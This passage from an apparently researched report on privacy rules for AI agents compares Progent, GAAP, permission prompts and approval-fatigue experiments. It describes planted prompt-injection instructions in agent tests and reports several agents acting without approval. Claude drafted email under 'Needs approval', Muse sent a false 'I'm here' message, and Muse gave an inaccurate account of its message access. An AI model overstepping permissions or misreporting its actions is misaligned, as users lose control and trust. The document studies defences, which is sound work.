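Code checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules. If a call matches a "forbid" rule or no rule, the code blocks it. The system can then end the run, ask the user, or send the agent an error message so that the agent can try something else. With these rules, the agent can email Ben about lunch, but it can't email a stranger or write to Ben about insulin. It could still tell Ben about the user's "blood sugar problem", because the rule matches words and not their meaning.

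Writing rules for every task would take a user far too long, so a language model can write them from her request and revise them as the agent learns more. That creates a new risk, because an attacker's text could persuade this model to add a permission. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can determine whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones block. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, a revision from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

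A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other revision needs approval. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and one item is to send her a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. Permission to use Slack expands what the agent may do, so it needs approval. When the agent then finds her Slack name, a rule limiting messages to that name narrows the permission, so it takes effect at once. If a later email contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger, the solver flags the new permission even if the email has manipulated the model that writes the rules.

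In the tests, 6% of rule revisions were expansions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the software approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

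These results concern rules that a model wrote for each task. A user's lasting privacy rules would be what Progent calls generic policies, which stay fixed and are checked first. Task rules can't override a ban or a permission in these policies, so if the user always allows email to colleagues, the agent may email them during a task that has nothing to do with email. Shi and colleagues didn't include generic bans in their AgentDojo tests, so the 1.0% doesn't measure how well a user's own privacy rules would work.

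Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, and it doesn't check text that the agent shows to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver helps with the second problem only if someone reviews each update that would loosen the rules or the user sets the software to refuse all such updates.

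### GAAP: labels that follow the data

Permissions set for each tool can fail to stop a disclosure that takes several steps. Suppose a user lets the agent read her files and send email to colleagues. Ben, a colleague, asks why she missed a meeting, so the agent reads a letter from her clinic and replies that she was having a scan. She has allowed both tools and approved the recipient, and the reply contains none of the words in her "forbid" rule.

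Information-flow labels can catch this. Software attaches a label to the letter when the agent reads it, and copies that label to everything the agent produces from the letter. The reply to Ben carries the label however the agent words it, so the software can check whether Ben may receive information from the letter. Simple versions have only two labels, public and private, and stop private data from reaching public places.

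*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAAP that gives each item its own label.

1. The agent's model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "home address", without seeing the address itself.
2. Separate software runs the plan. It fetches the address from a store of the user's data and labels it.
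3. Anything that a later step makes from the address gets the same label.
4. Before each call to an outside service, the software looks up whether the user has allowed every labelled item in it to go to that recipient. If she hasn't decided yet, it asks her and saves her answer.

The software must identify who receives the data in each tool call. Saving a file online reveals it to the storage company, while an email reveals its contents to the mail provider and the recipient. GAAP identifies the recipients from short descriptions of each tool, which developers or users write in advance. Without these descriptions, it would have to request permission to share all the user's files with everyone she can email, instead of permission to send one file to one address.

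Labels also have to last beyond a single task. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, a confirmation it fetches from the airline the next day may contain that number. GAAP logs past disclosures, so it can label the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number before the agent forwards it to a friend.

An action can reveal private data without containing any. If a plan emails Ben only when a test result is positive, an email that just reads "Can we talk?" gives the result away. GAAP therefore labels every step that depends on the result.

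Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of planted instruction on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data. Two alternatives, a model that judged each call and a version of Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, each let five of the seven kinds succeed on at least one task. These results are good evidence that the labels work. But the tests mostly used permissions set in advance, so they don't show what happens when a user approves a request she should have refused.

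GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save her answers. Because 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, saved answers would probably help less with more varied work. Tsai and Bagdasarian's design asked 0.2 questions per task, because its model often classified disclosures as safe without asking the user.

Two sets of ordinary tasks cost $81 to run with GAAP and $28 without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. In one of the sets, the success rate was also about 10% lower with GAAP.

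Labels can also spread too far. If a model reads the user's whole inbox before planning its next step, everything it writes afterwards must carry the labels of every message, and the software will prompt the user about harmless replies. GAAP limits the problem by having each plan specify which results the model sees. None of the 20 tasks failed because of excess labels.

GAAP's permissions specify the type of information and the recipient, but not the purpose. If the user lets a courier have her address for one parcel, the permission lasts until she withdraws it, unless she chose "just once". GAAP can't protect details she types into her own request, and it isn't designed to prevent harm other than disclosure.

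The three designs therefore fail in different places.

| Situation | AirGapAgent | Progent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger invents an emergency to get the user's medical history | safe if the first model left the history out | blocks the reply if it is a call that the rules exclude | blocks the reply or asks her |
| The agent rewords a clinic letter in an email to an approved colleague | safe if the first model left the letter out | lets it through unless the text matches a pattern | blocks the email or asks her |
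| Planted text tells the agent to delete files | not designed for this | blocks it unless the rules allow deletion | lets it through if no private data leaves |

### Where translation goes wrong

Code enforces a badly translated rule as reliably as a well translated one. Suppose a user writes "Never share my medical details", and a model turns this into a ban on sending anything from her Health folder. The ban doesn't cover the pharmacy bill in her inbox or the oncology appointment in her calendar, but it does block a gym receipt she saved in the folder.

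Different models can also interpret the same rules differently. Dhuri's rules file required agents to add a safeguard against processing a request twice, and also to do exactly what the task asked. These rules unintentionally conflicted on his tasks. Three agents followed the task. OpenAI's Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99% without the file to 68% with it. A user who switches models could likewise find that the new model applies her privacy rules differently.

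Structured rules avoid this step, because the user's entry is the internal rule. In nine of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, users can enter rules that the software applies exactly as written. The user, however, has to foresee problems, for example that medical information might turn up in a calendar. GAAP reduces both problems by asking the user about one actual disclosure at a time, such as whether a particular file may go to a particular person. These questions are easier to understand, but the user has to answer more of them.

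### What the survey found missing

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for the user (found in 12 systems), rules with a formal basis (11) and deterministic enforcement (12). They concluded that no system fully achieved all three. The closest, in their view, were AC4A, which accepts plain language but lacks a fully worked-out formal basis, and Prudentia, which uses formal labels but often interrupts the user.

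Their own lists don't quite support this conclusion, because a system called FORGE appears under all three headings. FORGE's users write rules in plain language, a model translates them into a formal notation, and code enforces the result. Progent arguably qualifies too when a model writes its rules. These systems still can't guarantee that the formal rule matches what the user meant. Michael and Roesner also found no system with a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

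Changing a rule later is often difficult. Only 6 of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission, and 2 of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from each decision to allow or deny an action but don't let the user undo what the system has learned. If a user lets the agent send her address to a plumber once, such a system may treat that as a lasting preference.

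### Five commercial agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents. Where the product allowed it, they gave each agent limited access to a test mailbox or folder. They gave it tasks under each available setting and then tried to withdraw the access.

| Agent | How the user controlled it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
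| Claude Cowork (desktop) | approves access to a folder | she couldn't withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT (chat) | approves each action | she couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode (browser) | no permission settings | used Gmail without asking |
| Codex (desktop) | approves actions or turns on an automatic reviewer | the reviewer covered every tool in the session |

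The Claude case is the most serious for anyone who relies on a written setting. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee that Claude would ask first, though a draft does little harm until someone sends it.

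A new Cowork session didn't carry over old permissions, but the earlier session stayed in the app's history. If the user reopened it, the agent could still read or delete files in the folder. The only remedies the researchers found were changing the computer's own settings, where possible, or uninstalling the app.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's help page still listed the same three settings, but it also pointed to a way to make Claude ask before each use of a particular tool, in both chat and Cowork. That would give users the control that was missing in June, if they find the setting. The page covers online services such as mail, so it doesn't show whether users can now withdraw Cowork's access to a folder.

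The effect of "Needs approval" may also depend on the mode in which Claude runs. An unofficial training page, *2.2 Modes and Governance*, says that Claude asks for permission in Manual mode. But Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a developer's guide to limiting the agent's access, that in Auto mode "Needs approval" amounts to permission to use the tool. A user who checks only the tool's setting could wrongly expect Claude to ask first. "Blocked" is clearer, and Anthropic's help page describes how companies can use it to let Claude search email but not send it.

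The findings about ChatGPT and Codex date from June and may no longer hold. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents now uses an approach from Tsai and Bagdasarian's research to check tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the calls run.

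## How far privacy rules reduce disclosure

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Meta's agent Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for that evening. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. When the buyer arrived, Robb's account automatically sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

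The first reports said that Muse had shared Robb's address without permission. Meta replied that Muse usually asks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). But when Robb went through the records with Meta, he found that he had given permission. During setup, Muse had asked whether it could send messages to Marketplace buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta concluded that Muse had not broken his privacy settings, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly (SMARTmania, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*).

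Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate agent, the Sentinel, which must approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel looks for an existing rule that authorises the action and asks the user only if it finds none. "Allow Always" was such a rule, so the Sentinel seems to have worked as designed.

A rule such as "Ask me before you give anyone my address" would have prevented the disclosure if it overrode the broader permission to send messages. Robb could also have allowed Muse to share the address only after he had accepted an offer, which would have required him to answer one question per sale. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the rule he set afterwards, that Muse must not agree to a pickup without checking with him. That rule covers the appointment but not the address, so a buyer who only asks where the keyboard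 is could still receive the address through the template.

Privacy rules would not have prevented every error. "Yep, I'm here!" was false, and Muse had no evidence that Robb was at home, so the gate needed to check whether the statement was true. Muse also seems to have ignored a limit Robb did set when it suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item. Meta acknowledged that error.

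### General privacy instructions

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to protect the user's privacy. This is weaker than a user's own rule because it doesn't specify any data or recipient. *PRIVACYSKILLS* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an instruction changes where agents look for information. In one of its 55 simulated tasks, an agent booking a ride from the airport needs to know the user's arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport and payment details. All three give the same answer, so the agent doesn't need to open the private account.

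Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. An instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered this only to 28.9%, and one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, opened confidential sources slightly more often with the instruction alone than without it. Labels that rated how intrusive each source was, and marked the confidential one "extreme", reduced the average to 22.7%. The labels and instruction together reduced it to 15%.

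Without any guidance, the most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the confidential source in only 10% of runs, mainly because it often asked the user instead. When the prompt said the user couldn't reply, the rate rose to 42%, close to the five-model average of 45%. The higher figure may be closer to ordinary use, since people often use an agent so they can do something else. Telling the agent that the task was urgent made no difference.

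Biéchy and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent obtained the information and completed the task, so these percentages don't show whether privacy guidance caused more failures. Opening a travel account also doesn't disclose its contents to an outsider, but once the passport number is in the agent's context, the agent can include it in a later message.

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures disclosure directly in simulated conversations between agents. In the paper's example, Emily sends her assistant a meeting time and her ID number. Her subordinate Mike asks the assistant's agent for both, but he is entitled only to the time, so the agent should withhold the ID number.

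The researchers compared three defences. The first was a general privacy prompt. The second was a guard, a separate model that read each outgoing message and allowed or blocked it. The third was an adviser, a separate model that read what had just arrived and told the agent what to share before it replied. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary requesters trying to get the private items. The second is for requesters that the researchers had optimised to be more persuasive, for example by falsely claiming that the owner had consented.

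| Defence | Private items protected | Useful items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% → 8.8% | 81.2% → 94.9% |
| General privacy prompt | 48.1% → 11.8% | 73.1% → 94.1% |
| Guard | 47.0% → 19.6% | 82.0% → 89.8% |
| Adviser | 75.9% → 38.1% | 86.9% → 89.8% |

With ordinary requesters, the general prompt protected about an eighth more of the private items but also made the agent withhold some useful ones. With persuasive requesters, it gave almost no benefit. Some of the guard's failures occurred because it reasoned that, since nobody had blocked the private data from reaching the agent, passing the data on was acceptable. These figures come from only 15 scenarios, so the small difference between the prompt and the guard means little, but the adviser's lead is large.

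Wen and colleagues then improved each defence using its own failures and tested it on 100 new scenarios. Without a defence, the agent protected 36.8% of private items and shared 80.7% of useful ones. With the adviser, it protected 94.2% and shared 80.6%. With the improved prompt, it protected 85.1% and shared 82.7%. With the guard, it protected 83.6% but shared only 69.0%, because the guard blocked messages without explaining how to correct them. Some agents rewrote and re-sent a message several times, then gave up on sharing anything.

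When the researchers searched for new persuasion tactics against the improved defences, protection fell to 79.5% with the adviser, 55.1% with the prompt and 50.3% with the guard. High protection could also result from refusing too often. An adviser trained only to protect private items protected 97.4% of them, but the agent shared only 48.0% of the useful items.

These defences had no user-set rules to apply, so the models had to guess what the owner would want. Each scenario specified who was entitled to what, but Wen and colleagues used this information only for grading, reasoning that users often can't write down every privacy norm. One of the models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, relies on detailed written rules, and without them it did little better than the ordinary version of the same model. A rule such as "My ID number goes to nobody" might have helped considerably, but Wen and colleagues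 didn't test this.

### Rules that sort a user's data

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, came closer to testing user-set rules. They divided each simulated user's data into two groups. An agent could freely use "low" items, such as a name or a food preference, but needed permission to use "high" items, such as a phone or ID number. The agent then had to book appointments, order food and fill in government forms in ten imitation phone apps.

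These apps logged every entry, even if the agent never submitted the form, whereas an ordinary app keeps no record of text that someone types and then deletes. The researchers then checked whether the agent had requested permission for data it didn't need, typed contact details into an unnecessary promotional box, or filled in optional personal fields.

The study combined the checks into a privacy score from 0 to 1 and counted how often an agent completed the task with a score of at least 0.7. When all three checks apply, an agent that completely fails one can score at most 0.67, so its run doesn't count.

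| Model | Tasks completed | Completed with adequate privacy | Share of completed tasks with adequate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% | 69% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% | 44% |

All five models date from late 2025 or early 2026. Claude completed the most tasks, but it also reached more forms and tended to fill in too much of them. An average privacy score could therefore be misleadingly high for a weak agent that fails before it reaches a form.

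Optional fields were the hardest check for every model. Suppose a form has an optional date-of-birth field between required fields for phone number and gender. An agent that knows the date can fill it in, and if the user has classed her date of birth as "low", doing so doesn't break her rule. She would need a rule that also covers purpose, such as allowing the agent to enter personal data only in required fields. A gate could enforce that with ordinary code wherever the form marks its required fields.

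The simulated user granted every request, so the test measured the agents' restraint but not the effect of a refusal. It also had no comparison group without the rules, so it can't show how much disclosure the rules prevented. The evidence for enforced rules is stronger, since GAAP, the system that labels private data, blocked every attempted extraction in its tests. But none of these studies used the same tasks to compare a general instruction, a user's written rules and those same rules enforced by code.

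Tang and colleagues also tested whether agents remember what a user wants. In 50 pairs of tasks, an agent could save a preference during the first task and had to apply it in the second. Claude did so in 72% of pairs and Gemini in 20%. These were ordinary preferences, but an agent could overlook a saved privacy rule in the same way. Robb's new rule about pickups would therefore be safer as a setting that the Sentinel checks than as a message to Muse.

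### What checks on single actions miss

An agent can reveal a secret before it answers anyone, so filtering its answers, as a developer might do with a chatbot, won't catch every leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, June 2026), a survey, traces leaks through database queries, tool-call details, stored memories and messages to other agents. For example, an agent that searches the web for a user's medicine and dose reveals both to the search company, even if it never mentions them in an email. If the agent saves a note about the user's scan, it may reveal the scan a week later when explaining to a friend why she can't come to lunch. The survey cites a test in which several agents working together exposed much more in their internal messages than in their final answers.

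The same data may also be available from a second source that the user's rule doesn't cover. According to the Los Angeles Times, a journalist reported that Muse had read notifications on his computer, including ones from his messaging app, without specific permission. Meta said users have to turn on two settings before Muse can do this, but the journalist said he hadn't granted those permissions.

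A gate that treats each search, memory entry and internal message as a separate disclosure could still miss what they reveal together. Suppose a manager lets her agent tell colleagues the average salary of a group but never one person's salary. On Monday, a colleague learns that the average for a team of five is $60,000. On Friday, he asks for the average without Ben, which is $57,500. The totals are $300,000 and $230,000, so he can work out that Ben earns $70,000, even though both answers followed the manager's rule.

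Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, and distinguish it from inference, in which someone deduces a secret from a single response. Of the nine kinds of control they compared, only information-flow control, the labelling method that GAAP uses, covered both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. Ordinary access control, which limits what the agent may open, covered neither. They therefore recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced mechanism, although they consider its use in agents to be at an early stage.

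Labels alone wouldn't let the manager share the first average and withhold the second, because both come from salary data and carry the same label. A rule against disclosing anything derived from salaries blocks both answers, while a rule that permits averages allows both. To share only the first, the software has to keep a record of what the colleague already knows and calculate what the next answer would add. It can't do this if he got Monday's figure from somebody else.

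Differential privacy, another defence for statistics, adds random noise to each answer so that no one person's data changes the result much. But each answer still reveals a little more, so the limit on disclosure has to cover all the answers together. Lahjouji and Colaco list this as an open problem for agents, because a single session can include many queries as well as other kinds of disclosure.

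Memory also makes it hard to change a rule later, because a stricter rule may stop new disclosures to the agent but leave old copies in place. None of the controls in the survey deletes information that an agent has already stored or withdraws permission to use it. Users of OpenAI's assistants, called dots, can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but the Los Angeles Times reports that this doesn't delete what the agent has already received. They have to request deletion separately.

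The leakage tests probably don't capture the full risk for an assistant that has a mailbox and a memory and can talk to other agents. Lahjouji and Colaco found that each existing benchmark mainly tests one place where data can leak, and that none tests an agent across all these places under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass separate tests on databases and memory and still copy a salary from a database into its memory, then send it to another agent the next day.

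### P3P and self-declared codes

Even a complete rule fails if the software checks it against false information. Web browsers had this problem with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002. Websites described their privacy practices in a form that software could read, and browsers compared these descriptions, some of which were false, with each user's settings.

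Microsoft's Internet Explorer used P3P to decide which cookies to accept. Cookies are small files that websites store on a user's computer, often to recognise her later. A site could send each cookie with a compact policy, a series of short codes stating, for example, what data the site collected and who received it. The user chose one of six privacy levels. At the default level, the browser rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertiser, if it had no compact policy or if its codes indicated that the site collected identifying information without giving the user a choice.

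In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for meaningless codes, missing information and contradictions. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. The share was lower by domain name, at 24%, because some companies ran many sites with the same mistake. Of the 100 most-visited websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors.

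Internet Explorer didn't block cookies for 98% of the faulty policies, because it checked only for combinations of codes that indicated bad practices. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether required ones were missing. Amazon's policy consisted of the meaningless code "AMZN", and Facebook's had consisted of "HONK" in 2009, so neither contained a combination that the browser would block.

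Some of the mistakes were typing errors, but Leon and colleagues concluded that most came from website administrators who wanted to keep their cookies from being blocked and paid little attention to accuracy. Some of these administrators had nothing to hide. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a company's own page as a third party's, and Microsoft's support site suggested a compact policy as a fix. That policy was invalid, and it appeared on 2,756 of the sites.

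A policy could also be false without containing errors that software could detect. One technology blog published a well-formed policy that would get cookies past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites used it. The researchers examined 30 of them by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the codes. The 34% is therefore a minimum. Outside certification didn't solve the problem either. Of the 391 sites with both a compact policy and a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, 134 had errors in their codes.

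Cranor, who worked on P3P for about seven years, later wrote that it was nearly dead and practically useless to users. By then Google was sending a compact policy that read "This is not a P3P policy!", which Internet Explorer accepted. No regulator had announced an investigation into any site's false codes. She argues that such a standard needs both incentives and enforcement. If browsers and search engines favour sites with good declarations, more sites will adopt the standard, but those sites will also have more reason to lie.

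Privacy rules for agents can also depend on other people's statements. In the simulated conversations, requesters obtained private items by falsely claiming consent. GAAP relies on short descriptions of who receives the data each tool sends, and a developer could leave a recipient out. The intrusiveness labels that Biéchy and colleagues tested came from researchers who had nothing to gain from them, but a company labelling its own service could choose "minimal" to get more data from users.

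A gate can avoid Internet Explorer's simplest mistake by blocking an action when a declaration is missing or meaningless, as Progent blocks tool calls that match no rule. This wouldn't have stopped the sites that copied the well-formed policy from the blog. To catch a false declaration, the software needs evidence from someone other than the party that benefits from it. For example, it can compare the address a payslip is being sent to with the landlord's address in the user's contacts. It can't confirm that the landlord will keep a promise to delete the payslip afterwards, so a rule that depends on that promise protects the user only if someone can find out that he broke it and hold him to account.

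## How people set rules and approve actions

Many confidence gates send doubtful actions to users, who also set most privacy rules, so both controls depend on how carefully users read and choose. The simulation that tested CASEL assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures. But when Anthropic planted dangerous commands among an agent's permission requests, people stopped only 14% of those commands.

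### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for permission. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the command and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two modes.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

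The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which determine the other figures in this table.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If they had checked everything the reviewer allowed, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the reviewer's own rate.

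Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two points either way. The bigger doubt is whether the result applies to ordinary use. The project was artificial, so a bad command couldn't destroy a tester's own work, and each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the false-alarm rate.

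### The threshold with an inattentive reviewer

The formula for the execution threshold, 1 − q/(rL), gives 99.9% for a 50-cent question, a $500 mistake and a perfect reviewer. With the testers' detection rate, r = 0.136, it gives

1 − 0.50/(0.136 × 500) ≈ 99.3%

The agent should therefore still ask about almost every action with that much at stake, but asking helps little. If an action is 95% likely to be right, running it directly has an expected cost of $25, and asking someone who catches 13.6% of mistakes reduces that only to $22.10. Even if the agent asks whenever its confidence is below 99.3%, most of the harm still occurs because the user approves the mistaken actions.

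If a mistake costs $5, the threshold drops to about 26%. Above that, the agent does better to run an action than to ask about it, even if the action is probably wrong, though dropping the action may be better than either.

The formula also treats each question separately, but in the experiment people's attention seemed to decline with each one. If r falls from 0.17 to 0.05, a question about the same $500 action prevents $1.25 of expected loss instead of $4.25. Asking about a harmless file can therefore cost the user more than the 50 cents, because it can make her less likely to notice a dangerous command later.

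These calculations assume that people notice an agent's ordinary mistakes as often as the testers noticed planted commands. A user might notice mistakes more often with her own bank account, where she knows what she owes, or less often with an invoice that looks normal.

### Approvals and standing rules in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39%. This suggests that people are more willing to object to a plan, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of design. A developer could therefore ask for approval once, before the work starts, and describe the consequential actions in the plan.

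Many users have also reduced how often agents ask them for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that allows shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have almost equally broad rules for interpreters such as Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

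A rule that allows an interpreter is broad because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. Suppose the agent asks to run a Python program that adds up expenses. The user approves it, then approves a slightly different version, and after the tenth request she allows all Python commands. This is the easiest way to stop the repeated requests, but it covers far more than the ten programs she has seen. She was thinking of spreadsheets, but the agent can now write and run a Python program that deletes her files or uploads them.

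Anthropic's auto mode now suspends rules that would let any program run, so commands covered by those rules still go to the automatic reviewer. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from agents, in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

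People also reported being more careful when they saw more risk. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. However, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense for protecting files from damage, but less so for protecting privacy, because an agent has to read a secret before it can disclose it. These answers are self-reported, and people who approve requests without looking may not realise how often they do it.

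Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, a user who refuses to let the agent delete a folder may get a request to delete its files one by one.

### Rules that people set in advance

Setting a few clear rules before the work starts should avoid the fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

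One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the user. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Total time |
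|---|---|---|---|
| User, for each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model, then user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, it differed statistically reliably from the group that approved every action, but not from the group with the model. The time saved by asking fewer questions could also be due to chance.

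The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When "ask" rules triggered questions about unrequested actions, people approved 67% of those actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

Part of this gap arose because people who had chosen "never" for private data weren't asked about reading messages, which left a more permissive group to answer. But a gap remains when everyone in the rules group is counted. The agent read the private messages of 19 out of 35 people (54%) in that group, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had already set rules assumed that the remaining requests were safe, though Yan didn't isolate the cause.

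Some approvals may not have been mistakes. One action the study counted as unrequested was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and at least 84% of each group approved it when asked. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The result is good evidence that people avoid committing to firm rules, but weaker evidence about how much harm follows.

People blocked 60% of the unrequested actions in Yan's study, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Two differences may help explain this. Yan's approval requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's showed a command. Also, 7 of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, so people had reason to keep looking for problems, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session.

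### Access to messages on a Mac

A user can also read a permission request and still not understand what it covers. In September 2026, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten was testing the agent Muse on a Mac and an iPhone. He had been discussing the latest iPhone with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested the conversation as a topic for an article. Aten reported that Muse had read his notifications. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he had not knowingly let Muse read his messages.

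When Aten asked, Muse replied that its Mac app could see incoming notifications but not old messages. He then found that the app was copying his Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

Meta rejected both accounts. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, the company says Muse needs both a Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app open almost all the files on the computer, before it can read messages. Meta also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

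In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an independent Mac developer, describes trying to reproduce the problem. He wrote a test program to open the Messages database, but the Mac blocked it because it didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another app that did have access, the Mac displayed a confirmation request that Aten would have noticed. His tests support Meta's description of how the permission works, but they can't show what settings Aten's Mac had that day.

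If Aten turned on access during setup, he gave a permission that he didn't remember or understand. If he didn't, the protection failed. Either way, he couldn't find out by asking the agent, because its answer was wrong. A user needs a record from the operating system that lists which permissions they gave and when, and what the agent then read.

Full Disk Access is easy to grant without realising how much it includes. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app tries to open a protected file, macOS blocks it but adds the app to a list in the settings, with its switch turned off. The developer can then ask the user to turn the switch on. Doing so gives the app access to her mail, messages, browser data and backups, even if she wanted help with only one conversation.

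Apple created the setting for programs such as backup software, which has to copy everything. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, points out that an agent with the same access can interpret what it reads and act on it. The setting controls which files an app can open, but not whether the agent may then send an email about them.

### Apple's new controls

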